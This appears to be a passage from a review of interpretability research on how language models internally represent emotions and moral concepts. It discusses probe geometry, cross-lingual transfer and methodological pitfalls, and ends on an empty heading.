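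*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found that emotions form a V instead, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Many psychologists now prefer this shape for human emotions too, because very pleasant and very unpleasant states both tend to be intense. Choi and Weber studied Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, an open French model, again with GoEmotions. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then drew a map that reproduced these distances as closely as possible. The map matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

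The circle and the V may differ partly because the studies used different methods. Choi and Weber included neutral comments as a point on their map, whereas Sun and colleagues subtracted them from every emotion and fitted the axes to ratings. Choi and Weber also found that the V curves gently enough that straight directions describe the emotions well locally, which supports using those directions as probes.

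Both shapes are flat pictures of something that has many more dimensions. One way to count them is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one axis. If ten axes share the variance equally, the ratio is 10, and if one axis has nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. Choi and Weber obtained about 17 for Gemma, where a map of their 20 emotions could have at most 19 dimensions. Part of this comes from their measure of distance. Their classifiers could separate Gemma's emotions with average accuracy above 90%, so most pairs were about equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points need 19 dimensions. They also used only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma, which probably made the emotions look more distinct than they usually are.

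Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, reached a lower count with a different method. They asked seven open models to identify the emotion in 36,308 GoEmotions comments, then sorted the resulting activations into groups without using the labels. In every model, the groups were most clearly separated when there were two, which largely divided positive from negative comments. Yet the average activations for the 28 emotion categories spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, and trained probes could recover much of the finer detail. The pairs of categories most often grouped together also made sense, with fear and nervousness among the top three pairs in every model.

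The most prominent division is thus valence, or whether an emotion is good or bad, with a lot of finer structure beneath it. A monitoring probe that measured only valence would give similar readings for desperation and grief, although a developer might want an alarm for only one of them. Finding the finer directions requires labelled examples.

Some of this structure is shared across languages and kinds of text. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied versions of Llama, OLMo and Ministral, a smaller Mistral model. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions and found the main directions along which the activations varied. They then compared the average position of each emotion with its position in eight sets of human-written text, including Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average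 cosine similarities were between 0.83 and 0.94. But probes in this shared space identified the emotion of individual texts only 39–47% of the time, which matters for monitors because they have to classify individual texts. The activity was also spread across many neurons and layers. According to Hollowell, the leading directions in this study looked more like valence and dominance than valence and arousal.

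In *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, Du, Lu and colleagues studied models' choices without examining their activations. They repeatedly gave models three items from a set of 2,180 emotional videos and asked which was the odd one out. One model saw the videos and another read descriptions of them. From more than 12 million answers, the team calculated a position for every video in a 30-dimensional space. Some dimensions corresponded to particular emotions, such as anger or nostalgia, some to continuous qualities like valence, and others to a mixture. The positions predicted brain activity in five people who had watched the videos, in some regions at least as accurately as human ratings did. This is good evidence that the models judge emotional similarity much as people do, but it does not show that their activations have the same 30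 dimensions.

### Whose emotion the vectors track

If the "afraid" vector becomes active while Claude is answering a frightened user, it might reflect the user's fear, the assistant's response or simply the subject of the sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

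The vectors seem to track the emotion relevant to the current text and to what is likely to come next. In a sentence about one happy person and one calm person, for example, the "calm" vector becomes active again when a later pronoun refers to the calm one. But earlier text still affects them. If a user says their marriage has been going badly and then mentions an anniversary party, the later layers carry some of the earlier mood into the words about the party.

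The model might still have a lasting emotional state that these vectors miss, so the team searched for one. They generated dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but might express it, hide it or talk about something else. They then trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, using the activations during that character's turns. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

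This result looked promising, but the probe failed on ordinary documents. Its activations there were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They suggest that if Claude does track a character's lasting state, it may represent that state in a way a linear probe cannot read, or store the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed.

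Researchers found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The two sets of vectors are nearly at right angles, but emotions are arranged in much the same way within each set. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the researchers got very similar vectors when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

These results complicate the use of emotion directions as warning signs. A high "desperate" reading is hard to interpret unless the monitor also accounts for whose turn it is, because a desperate user and a desperate assistant activate much the same direction. Desperation may also affect the conversation later even if the reading at one token is low.

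### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help to produce this behaviour. The claim depends on both the geometry and experiments in which steering with the vectors changed what Claude did. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could have subjective experience. They also note that the same vectors apply to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, whereas a person feels emotions from a single point of view.

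Some critics think that even this claim goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), psychologists who study emotion, argue that an emotion must both interpret a situation in light of its context and reorganise how a person processes information in response. When someone becomes afraid, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster and their body prepares to act. These changes last for a while and then fade as the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude's vectors influence its output in the same way as any other feature of the context, without this wider reorganisation. They do not object to the lack of a body or of conscious feeling.

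They also find the vectors suspiciously consistent. Brain imaging studies have not found a reliable pattern for each emotion, and the same emotion can look quite different across people and occasions. A single, stable fear vector therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what "fear" means than like fear.

This second objection is weaker than it appears. Averaging 1,200 stories will produce one vector for fear however much the stories differ, just as averaging many brain scans would produce one image. We therefore can't infer from the vector's existence how much Claude's processing of fear varies from case to case.

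The objection about reorganisation is stronger but partly untested. Goldenberg and Gross are right that a language model performs the same sequence of operations for every token. However, how strongly each token attends to earlier ones depends on the activations, so an active fear vector could in principle make later layers attend more to threatening parts of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured what Claude wrote and chose, and those measurements cannot show whether this happens. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses. They do not require a biological brain, since they think a group of people can have a collective emotion.

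The two sides also disagree about persistence. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that it may be the wrong test for a system that can look up earlier text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical critique, replies in effect that looking things up is not enough. It asks whether past events become part of a system's present emotional dynamics and values or are merely retrieved as context. The failed search for a lasting state is compatible with mere retrieval, but it does not rule out the deeper integration.

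*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations that usually go with it. Stories about desperate people, for example, are also stories about deadlines, threats and dwindling options. The circular layout doesn't help to decide between these readings. People describe situations in emotional language, so both would predict much the same geometry. If the vectors represent situations, then reducing "desperation" changes only the part of the model's representation of its situation that matches human emotion words, and other parts that affect its behaviour may not change.

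A developer could still use the vectors for monitoring or steering without settling whether they should be called "emotions". The name becomes risky when it leads people to assume the vectors resemble human emotions in ways no one has measured. For instance, a person who has calmed down usually stays calm for a while, but Claude's "calm" vector can be active in one sentence and inactive in the next.

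## How are moral concepts arranged inside language models?

Researchers can compare the emotions they measure in a model with the circumplex, but psychologists have no map of morality that is as widely accepted. They still disagree about whether morality has one main dimension or several, so it is harder to say what a human-like arrangement of moral concepts would look like.

### One moral concern or several

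Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, holds that moral judgement draws on several innate concerns, called foundations. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has an opposite, such as cheating for fairness and degradation for sanctity. Later versions add liberty, opposed to oppression. The theory also predicts that the foundations form two clusters. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together.

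The main rival is the Theory of Dyadic Morality, in which Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm. On their account, someone who condemns flag-burning sees a victim in it, even if other people do not.

Evidence from people suggests that moral foundations are distinct but related. According to the review in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), surveys often find several correlated dimensions. Brain scans show overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity for different foundations. The division into individualizing and binding foundations is less well supported, because it varies between societies and may partly reflect psychologists' reliance on Western samples.

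Early work on language models looked for a single moral dimension. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in a model's sentence embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a sentence. An action's position along this direction broadly matched people's views of whether it was right or wrong.

A moral direction depends on the texts used to build it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) built moral directions from three datasets and compared them with a pooled direction. The cosine similarity was 0.53 for the direction built from fables and only 0.36 for the one built from everyday moral judgements.

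### Telling the foundations apart

Yu and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each of the five foundations in 14 models from four families, half of them base models. They started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a published set of one-sentence scenes in which someone violates a foundation. They used a model to expand each category to about 200 scenes, and human experts checked the results. A control category held breaches of social convention, which are odd or rude but not immoral. The care direction, for example, is the difference of means between the care scenes and the control scenes.

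The researchers then projected Reddit posts onto each direction. People had already labelled the posts by foundation, and the team kept only those with a single, high-confidence label. To compare the scores of, say, care posts with those of non-moral posts, they calculated

d = W / σ

W is the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match the other set, and σ is the typical spread of scores within a set. The result is a distance measured in standard deviations.

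In all 35 pairings of seven base models with five moral foundations, posts about the foundation scored higher than non-moral posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority was the easiest to separate, with a median difference of 0.39, and loyalty was the hardest, with 0.24. The base models must have learned these distinctions by predicting text, although post-training can strengthen or weaken them.

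The differences are consistent but small. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a labelled post would outscore a non-moral one about 55% of the time at a distance of 0.16, and about 69% of the time at 0.71. That is far too weak for a monitor that has to judge individual posts. But going from tidy one-sentence vignettes to Reddit posts is a demanding test, and the consistent differences suggest that the directions capture more than the vignettes' wording.

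The score of 35 out of 35 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the team reported only the layer with the largest separation in each case, chosen from layers where the labelled posts scored higher. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the labelled posts scored lower in 33% of layers, averaged across the foundations.

Yu and colleagues argue that these separate directions support a theory with several foundations over one based on harm alone. This inference is doubtful because a model could have separate directions for cheating and treason and still base its verdicts on harm. Schein and Gray claim that both seem wrong because they seem harmful, and they can accept that people distinguish the two. A better test would be to remove a harm direction and see whether the model still judges cheating and treason to be wrong.

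The moral foundations may also divide into smaller concepts. The team used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. In one Llama model, some of the patterns closest to the care direction responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

### What the directions share

Reblitz-Richardson studied how the directions for the six moral foundations relate to one another. The directions could coincide, in which case the model would represent only that a text is about morality in general. They could be at right angles, which would make the foundations unrelated categories, or they could be distinct but share a common part.

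The six probes trained on OLMo-2 1B fit the last description. At layer 7, every pair had a positive cosine, and the average was 0.26. Six probes built in the same way for non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) averaged 0.013. The common part is therefore not just a result of comparing marked text with neutral text. It may still reflect emotional charge rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two.

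For k directions with an average cosine of c, all about equally far apart, the common axis explains a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With six directions and an average cosine of 0.26, the common part is (1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6, or 38%, compared with about 17% for six unrelated directions. This is substantial, but most of what the six probes detect is specific to each moral foundation.

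The common part forms early in training. Averaged over the more reliable layers, the cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to acquire a broad distinction between moral and neutral text first, and its representations of the foundations then gradually become less similar.

Even so, the foundations are not the main way moral sentences differ inside the model. When Reblitz-Richardson sorted a larger model's activations into groups without using labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The best score was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. Emotional texts sorted in a similar way divide fairly clearly into positive and negative. Someone who wasn't already looking for the categories of Moral Foundations Theory would probably not find them in these activations.

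### The predicted split

The two studies mostly address different questions, although their conclusions sound opposed. Yu and colleagues say that models organise moral concepts in a way that matches human judgement, a claim that rests on whether a model separates the categories people use to label posts. Reblitz-Richardson finds no evidence of the structure that moral psychology predicts, in which those categories form an individualizing group and a binding group.

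On the grouping itself, the two studies largely agree. These are Reblitz-Richardson's cosines for layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average cosine is 0.265 for pairs from the same group and 0.260 for pairs from different groups. The theory predicts a clearly higher value for pairs from the same group.

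Yu and colleagues compared the foundations in pairs and did not find the predicted groups either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity stood apart from the others in 12. The table shows much the same pattern. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine, fairness is closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity have the lowest averages. The differences in the table are only a few hundredths, but the agreement is notable because the studies used different models, texts and methods.

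Reblitz-Richardson also ran a permutation test on the predicted split. The test measures how much higher the cosines are within the two groups than between them, then does the same for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. The number of possible divisions is

C(6, 3) / 2 = 20 / 2 = 10

The p-value is the share of these divisions that do at least as well as the predicted one. If the predicted division did best of the ten, the p-value would be 1/10, or 0.10. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, so this test could not have confirmed the predicted division even if the model had reproduced it perfectly. Failing the test is therefore not evidence against it.

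The ranking is more informative. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth out of ten at any layer of the 1B model, so it is unlikely to be a strong pattern there. Noise could still hide a weak pattern, since each direction comes from only 32 pairs of sentences. Testing more layers does not lower the smallest possible p-value, because each layer has the same six categories. Yu and colleagues' five foundations would face the same limit, because there are also ten ways to choose two of them. Eight categories in two groups of four would allow 35 divisions and lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03.

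The split varies so much between societies that even clear evidence that models lack it would not show that moral concepts are arranged differently in models than in people.

### When foundations conflict

Many situations a developer would worry about involve more than one moral foundation. Reblitz-Richardson had a model write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

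For each pair of foundations, a new probe learned to tell the dilemmas from neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the resulting direction u, scaled to length 1, could be built from the directions of the two foundations involved:

S = ‖projection of u onto the plane of the two foundations‖²

An S of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction is entirely a mixture of the two foundation directions. S averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes made from foundations that were not in the dilemma and 0.001 for random directions. The dilemma's own foundations therefore matter, but about 88% of a typical dilemma direction lies outside their plane. Using all six foundations instead of two accounted for only slightly more of the direction.

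The paper concludes that the remainder encodes the conflict itself, and that the model represents moral tension rather than a judgement already made. Neither conclusion is secure. The dilemmas read like short stories while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the separation between the two sets of directions to this difference in style. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs of sentences, which can make its direction noisy, and noise lowers S. The probes learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral text, so they could have missed a judgement encoded along another direction.

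The foundation probes scored a dilemma above its neutral partner more than 90% of the time. But as classifiers, using cut-off points learned from plain statements, the loyalty and authority probes did little better than chance. A developer who used the foundation probes as monitors would have to recalibrate them for each kind of text.

### Rules, consequences and ethical theories

Philosophers usually group ethical theories by what makes an action right. Deontology is based on rules and duties, utilitarianism on consequences for well-being, and virtue ethics on good character. A model might encode these approaches separately, or it might reduce them all to a single judgement of acceptability.

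Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models represent morality as a single scale from bad to good. They studied six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, using ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets of questions on deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They trained a probe on each set and tested it on the others. If there were only one scale, every probe should transfer about equally well. In Llama-3.3-70B, a deontology probe reached 67% accuracy on virtue questions, but a commonsense probe reached only 51% on justice questions, which is close to guessing.

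The researchers also asked whether conflict between theories makes a model less consistent. They scored it as

C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities given by the deontology and utilitarianism probes, and each confidence c is 2|p − 0.5|. If one probe gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so C = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In three models, questions with high scores also produced more varied answers when the team asked them repeatedly, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36. Hard questions might cause both the conflict and the inconsistency, however, and the team had not controlled for difficulty.

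The researchers' own follow-up checks cast more doubt on the probes. When they rephrased the questions without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions were only weakly correlated. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes had evidently learned a lot about how each set of questions was written. Since each theory has its own set, a probe's failure to transfer between theories could reflect the change of format as much as the change of theory.

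*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) partly addresses this problem by pairing each of two framings, rules and consequences, with each of two verdicts, permitting an action and prohibiting it. A probe therefore cannot use the verdict to identify the framing. Shi found one direction for framing and another for the verdict, and each was almost uncorrelated with the other property (correlations below 0.04). The result held in three models from different developers.

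This is stronger evidence that a model can separate how a moral question is argued from its answer than that it encodes deontology or utilitarianism as a theory. On newly worded questions, the framing direction was only modestly better than methods that use only the words, and Shi describes the finding as sensitivity to reasoning style rather than internalised moral reasoning.

Work on personas suggests more overlap. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B statements that a follower of some view might make, then looked for the entries in the last layer's activation that best identified each view. Five ethical positions, including utilitarianism and moral nihilism, shared 17.6% of the layer's 4,096 entries, while four political positions shared 9.4%. At most 1.4% of the entries were unique to any one ethical position, compared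 with up to 5.5% for a political one.

These figures count individual entries, but two concepts can use the same entries and still have directions at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. The overlap may also come from vocabulary, because utilitarians and nihilists both talk about right, wrong and morality, even when they reach opposite conclusions.

### English and Chinese

If a moral direction reflects the concept rather than the words for it, a probe trained in one language should work in another. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with English and Chinese in Llama-3.1. The study divided each moral foundation into a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal, which gave ten categories. A single probe for all ten was right 66% of the time in English and about 63% in Chinese, compared with 10% for guessing.

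The team then trained separate probes for each language and compared how well they transferred:

δ = accuracy(English → Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese → English)

Probes for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, transferred well between English and Chinese in both directions. Others worked much better in one direction. The Chinese probes for care and betrayal worked better on English than the English probes did on Chinese (δ ≈ −0.28 and −0.29). The pattern was reversed for the virtues of sanctity and authority (δ ≈ 0.30 and 0.22).

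Hu and colleagues attribute these differences to culture. They suggest, for instance, that Chinese text about care reflects the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, which is broader than avoiding harm. A probe trained on the broader concept would detect the narrower one, but not the reverse.

That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the English and Chinese sentences were not translations of one another. A model wrote them around keywords from an English dictionary of moral terms and a separately developed Chinese one, and the two dictionaries have different categories. The Chinese one lists an official's refusal of bribes under loyalty, whereas English speakers would probably call it fairness. There were also 2.6 times as many Chinese sentences as English ones, which could have helped the Chinese probes but cannot explain why the English probes did better on sanctity and authority.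 Repeating the test with translated sentences would show how much of the asymmetry remains when both languages use the same examples.

### Whose morality do the directions record?

A concept direction depends on how a model encodes a set of texts and on how people labeled them. The Chinese dictionary, for example, lists public demonstrations as a vice against authority. A probe trained on those labels could identify protests very accurately and classify them all as wrongdoing, even though many people would see a protest as an exercise of liberty.

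Directions with the same name can also stand for different things. Yu and colleagues' fairness direction points towards scenes of unfairness, while Hu and colleagues' direction points from unfairness to fairness. Reblitz-Richardson's direction points from neutral sentences to sentences about fairness or cheating, so a high reading doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has done anything wrong. A developer who wants a probe to warn of cheating needs to know which kind of direction it uses.

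Researchers increasingly use other models to write their example texts. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini expanded the vignettes for Yu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences for Reblitz-Richardson, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote them for Hu and colleagues. A model also wrote the statements that Cintas and colleagues used, which mostly reflect Western views. These models learned from similar text, so the studies may agree partly because their examples show the same typical kinds of cheating or disloyalty.

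A model's moral concepts also depend on the text it learned from. In a base Llama model, Yu and colleagues found sanctity-related patterns that responded to passages about the religious and moral education of Christian children. That model's concept of sanctity is at least partly Christian, and a model trained mainly on Hindu or Confucian texts might connect sanctity with different practices.

The best evidence on whose moral judgements models reproduce comes from their answers. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their datasets contains moral judgements collected separately from speakers of each language, so translation could not favour English. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those judgements, the models still scored 0.75 in English, but 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic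 and 0.32 in Hindi.

Farid and colleagues also examined explanations from one of the strongest models. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where the model appealed more to duty. The values associated with its decisions in each language were only sparsely and inconsistently related to those measured among that language's speakers. They conclude that switching languages changes the models' verdicts but doesn't make their reasoning more reflective of local values.

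The low scores in Hindi have at least two possible explanations. The models may apply a morality learned mostly from English text, or they may understand Hindi less well. Probes could help tell these apart. If a probe could recover Hindi speakers' judgements from the activations while the model gave different answers, the model would have the information but not use it. If no probe could, the problem would be in what the model had learned.

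People who share a language also disagree about morality. Moral Foundations Theory became influential partly because the weight people give each foundation helps predict their politics. Averaging a direction over many labelled texts hides these differences, and selecting the texts can remove them altogether. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with one high-confidence label. This made their test cleaner, but it left out many of the posts on which annotators were unsure or saw several foundations, which are the cases where it matters most whose morality a model has learned.

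## How much of the geometry could come from the text or the measuring method?

A probe that finds structure in a model's activations may be picking up something simpler than a concept, such as which words tend to appear together. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embeddings model, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone, might produce a similar emotion map. If so, the map can't show that Claude understands emotions as people do, because a much simpler model would produce a similar one.

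### What word associations can explain

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. A researcher can represent a passage by averaging its words' vectors. This ignores word order, so "the nurse calmed the frightened child" and "the child calmed the frightened nurse" get the same average. Anything a probe can recover from such averages does not require a language model.

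Barenholtz (2026) ran this test for emotions in *World Properties without World Models*. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt, including the ban on naming the emotion. On topics not used in the fitting, a story about the target emotion outscored a story about a different one 84–88% of the time. The static vectors picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even directions built from the emotion words alone were right 28–33% of the time.

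The ban on emotion words therefore removes less than it seems to. One of Anthropic's sample stories for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The story never uses "desperate", but it uses many words that often appear near that word. Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments written by people. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the scores by only about one point out of 100.

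These tests measured classification, not the circular layout. But Barenholtz cites earlier work that recovered people's ratings of valence and arousal from static vectors, so the Anthropic researchers' expectation was probably right. A human-like emotion map is mostly evidence that people write about similar emotions in similar words.

Word associations alone can't easily explain Claude's results on the Tylenol prompts, in which only the dose changed, or on a test of negation. In the negation test, Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In early layers, the emotion's vector was active at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, its activity had dropped to near zero in the negated version. An average of word vectors could not produce this result, because adding "not" shifts the average in much the same way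 whatever the emotion, and so could not cancel happiness in one sentence and fear in another.

Results on pain give a rough idea of how much language models add beyond static vectors. Barenholtz found that static vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with a score of 0.85–0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the original study, 25 language models scored 0.91–1.00. Static vectors scored only 0.66–0.71 at separating pain from intense but pleasant experiences, which every language model in the original study could do.

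### Why a perfect score can mean little

The probes that Reblitz-Richardson trained on OLMo-2 1B had 2,048 weights and one constant, or 2,049 adjustable numbers. Each probe learned from 64 sentences, half of them moral and half neutral. To fit them exactly, it has to satisfy

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 64

where xᵢ is the activation for a sentence and yᵢ is 1 if the sentence is moral and −1 if it is neutral. This is 64 equations with 2,049 unknowns. Unless some of the activations are redundant, a solution exists for every possible set of labels, and there are 2⁶⁴ of them, or about 18 billion billion. A researcher could label the sentences by tossing a coin and still get a perfect score on them.

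In two dimensions, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, as long as the points are not in a row, but it cannot always do so with four. In 2,048 dimensions, the limit is 2,049 points.

With 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, the probe's exact solutions form a space of 2,049 − 64 = 1,985 dimensions, and the training procedure determines which one the researcher gets. A perfect score on the training sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the probe's direction is the right one to compare with others.

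### Checks on a probe

The basic remedy is to test the probe on new examples. Reblitz-Richardson held out 16 sentences for each moral foundation, and every probe classified all 16 correctly at its best layer. At any given layer, a probe with chance accuracy would classify all 16 correctly once in 65,536 attempts. But a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

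Choosing the layer where a probe scores best also inflates its measured accuracy. If probes at 16 layers all guessed independently, the best of them would get about 72% of 16 sentences right on average. A researcher can measure this effect by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The score with the real labels then has to be higher than the score with shuffled labels.

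Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for different moral dilemmas. Pairs of directions whose dilemmas shared a foundation, such as care against fairness and care against loyalty, had an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for pairs that shared none. Shuffling which foundations went with which direction almost never produced a gap this large (p = 0.0001).

Another check is to run the same probes on the model before training. Their average accuracy there was 51%, so they rely on something the model learns in training. But after training, they were already 94–100% accurate at the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place. Much of what they detect could therefore be vocabulary.

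Resampling tests whether a direction depends on a few particular examples. Reblitz-Richardson redrew the 32 training pairs 200 times, allowing repeats, and retrained the probe each time. From layer 6 onwards, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with the original direction. But each redrawn set contains about 63% of the original pairs, so this method doesn't test whether entirely new sentences would give a similar direction.

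A comparison with independently written vignettes was less reassuring. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, difference-of-means directions from the two sets of texts had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 for the same foundation. These values are above chance in 4,096 dimensions, where random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but the directions were still 78 to 86 degrees apart. With only five vignettes per foundation, noise probably explains some of the gap.

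| Check | Problem it addresses | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on a different kind of text | Quirks of the training texts | Sofroniew and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson |
| Shuffled labels | Patterns that arise by chance | Reblitz-Richardson, for dilemmas |
| Matched comparison concepts | Effects of contrasting any marked text with neutral text | Yu and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson |
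| Resampling | Dependence on a few examples | Reblitz-Richardson, Hollowell |
| Untrained model | A probe that succeeds without any learned structure | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Static word vectors | Vocabulary | Barenholtz, for emotions |

### How the comparison texts change the angles

Concept directions can look related merely because a researcher subtracted the same neutral texts from each. Suppose two unrelated concepts have average activations a and b, the neutral texts have average n, and all three vectors are at right angles with length r. Then

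(a − n) · (b − n) = ‖n‖² = r²

Each difference has length √2 r, so the cosine between them is r² / (2r²) = 0.5. Their directions are therefore 60 degrees apart instead of 90, even though the concepts have nothing in common.

Reblitz-Richardson found almost exactly this in practice. Six non-moral concepts had an average cosine of 0.53 when they all shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, compared with 0.013 when each had its own matched sentences. The figure of 0.26 for the moral foundations came from matched sentences, so a shared pool cannot explain it. But the directions from the independent vignettes were computed with a shared neutral set, so their high average cosine (up to 0.62) is weak evidence that the foundations have something in common.

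The choice of comparison can also hide a relationship between two concepts. In the pain study, the researchers first subtracted control sentences that included some about fear, and the resulting pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with fear. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. Barenholtz saw the same pattern with static word vectors.

### Morality or emotional tone?

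Even with matched sentences, the common part of the moral directions could be emotional charge. A useful control would be directions for emotional but non-moral subjects, such as grief after a natural death or delight at good weather. If those directions shared as large a common part as the moral ones do, emotion would be the more likely explanation.

Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their vignettes with a program that scores text from −1 to 1 using word lists and simple rules. The average was −0.19 for authority, −0.07 for care, 0.21 for loyalty and 0.01 for the breaches of social convention that served as a control. The foundations therefore do not share a negative vocabulary. But scenes of disloyalty scored as positive and scenes in which someone violates care scored as nearly neutral, so the program seems to have measured wording more than how upsetting a scene is.

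### Texts written by models

Claude wrote the stories that Anthropic used to find Claude's emotion vectors. The "desperate" vector therefore reflects what Claude writes when asked for a desperate character, which may be narrower than desperation in ordinary text. Hollowell's replication in Gemma also used stories by Claude, so some of the agreement between the two models may come from Claude having written both sets of stories. That can't explain all of the agreement, since other teams found valence using Reddit comments written by people.

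Testing on held-out stories does little to address this, because the same author wrote them with the same habits. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to find lasting emotional states, and it did well on held-out dialogues but failed on ordinary documents. Their main emotion vectors generalized better, responding to appropriate passages in ordinary documents and largely agreeing with vectors built from dialogues instead of stories (average r² of 0.66).

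### Straight or curved?

All of these methods describe a concept by a straight direction. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a research post from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argues that emotions lie along a curved surface instead. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and recorded its activations at the end of each sentence. They also asked the model to rate six emotions in the story so far from 0 to 10. They then fitted a curved surface to the activations and traced each story's path across it as the mood changed.

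The difference matters when someone moves activations. Suppose excitement is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and calm is at (0, 1). The point halfway along the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre. This point is inside the circle rather than on it, so it may not correspond to any state the model normally has.

The post is better evidence that a curved description is possible than that it is necessary. Its picture of the emotions uses UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but can distort the distances between groups. A fairer test would fit a flat surface and a curved one with the same number of dimensions, then compare how well they predict activations from new stories. Straight directions can also work well on a gently curved surface if the steps are small, and Choi and Weber defended them on these grounds.

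### Neurons or directions?

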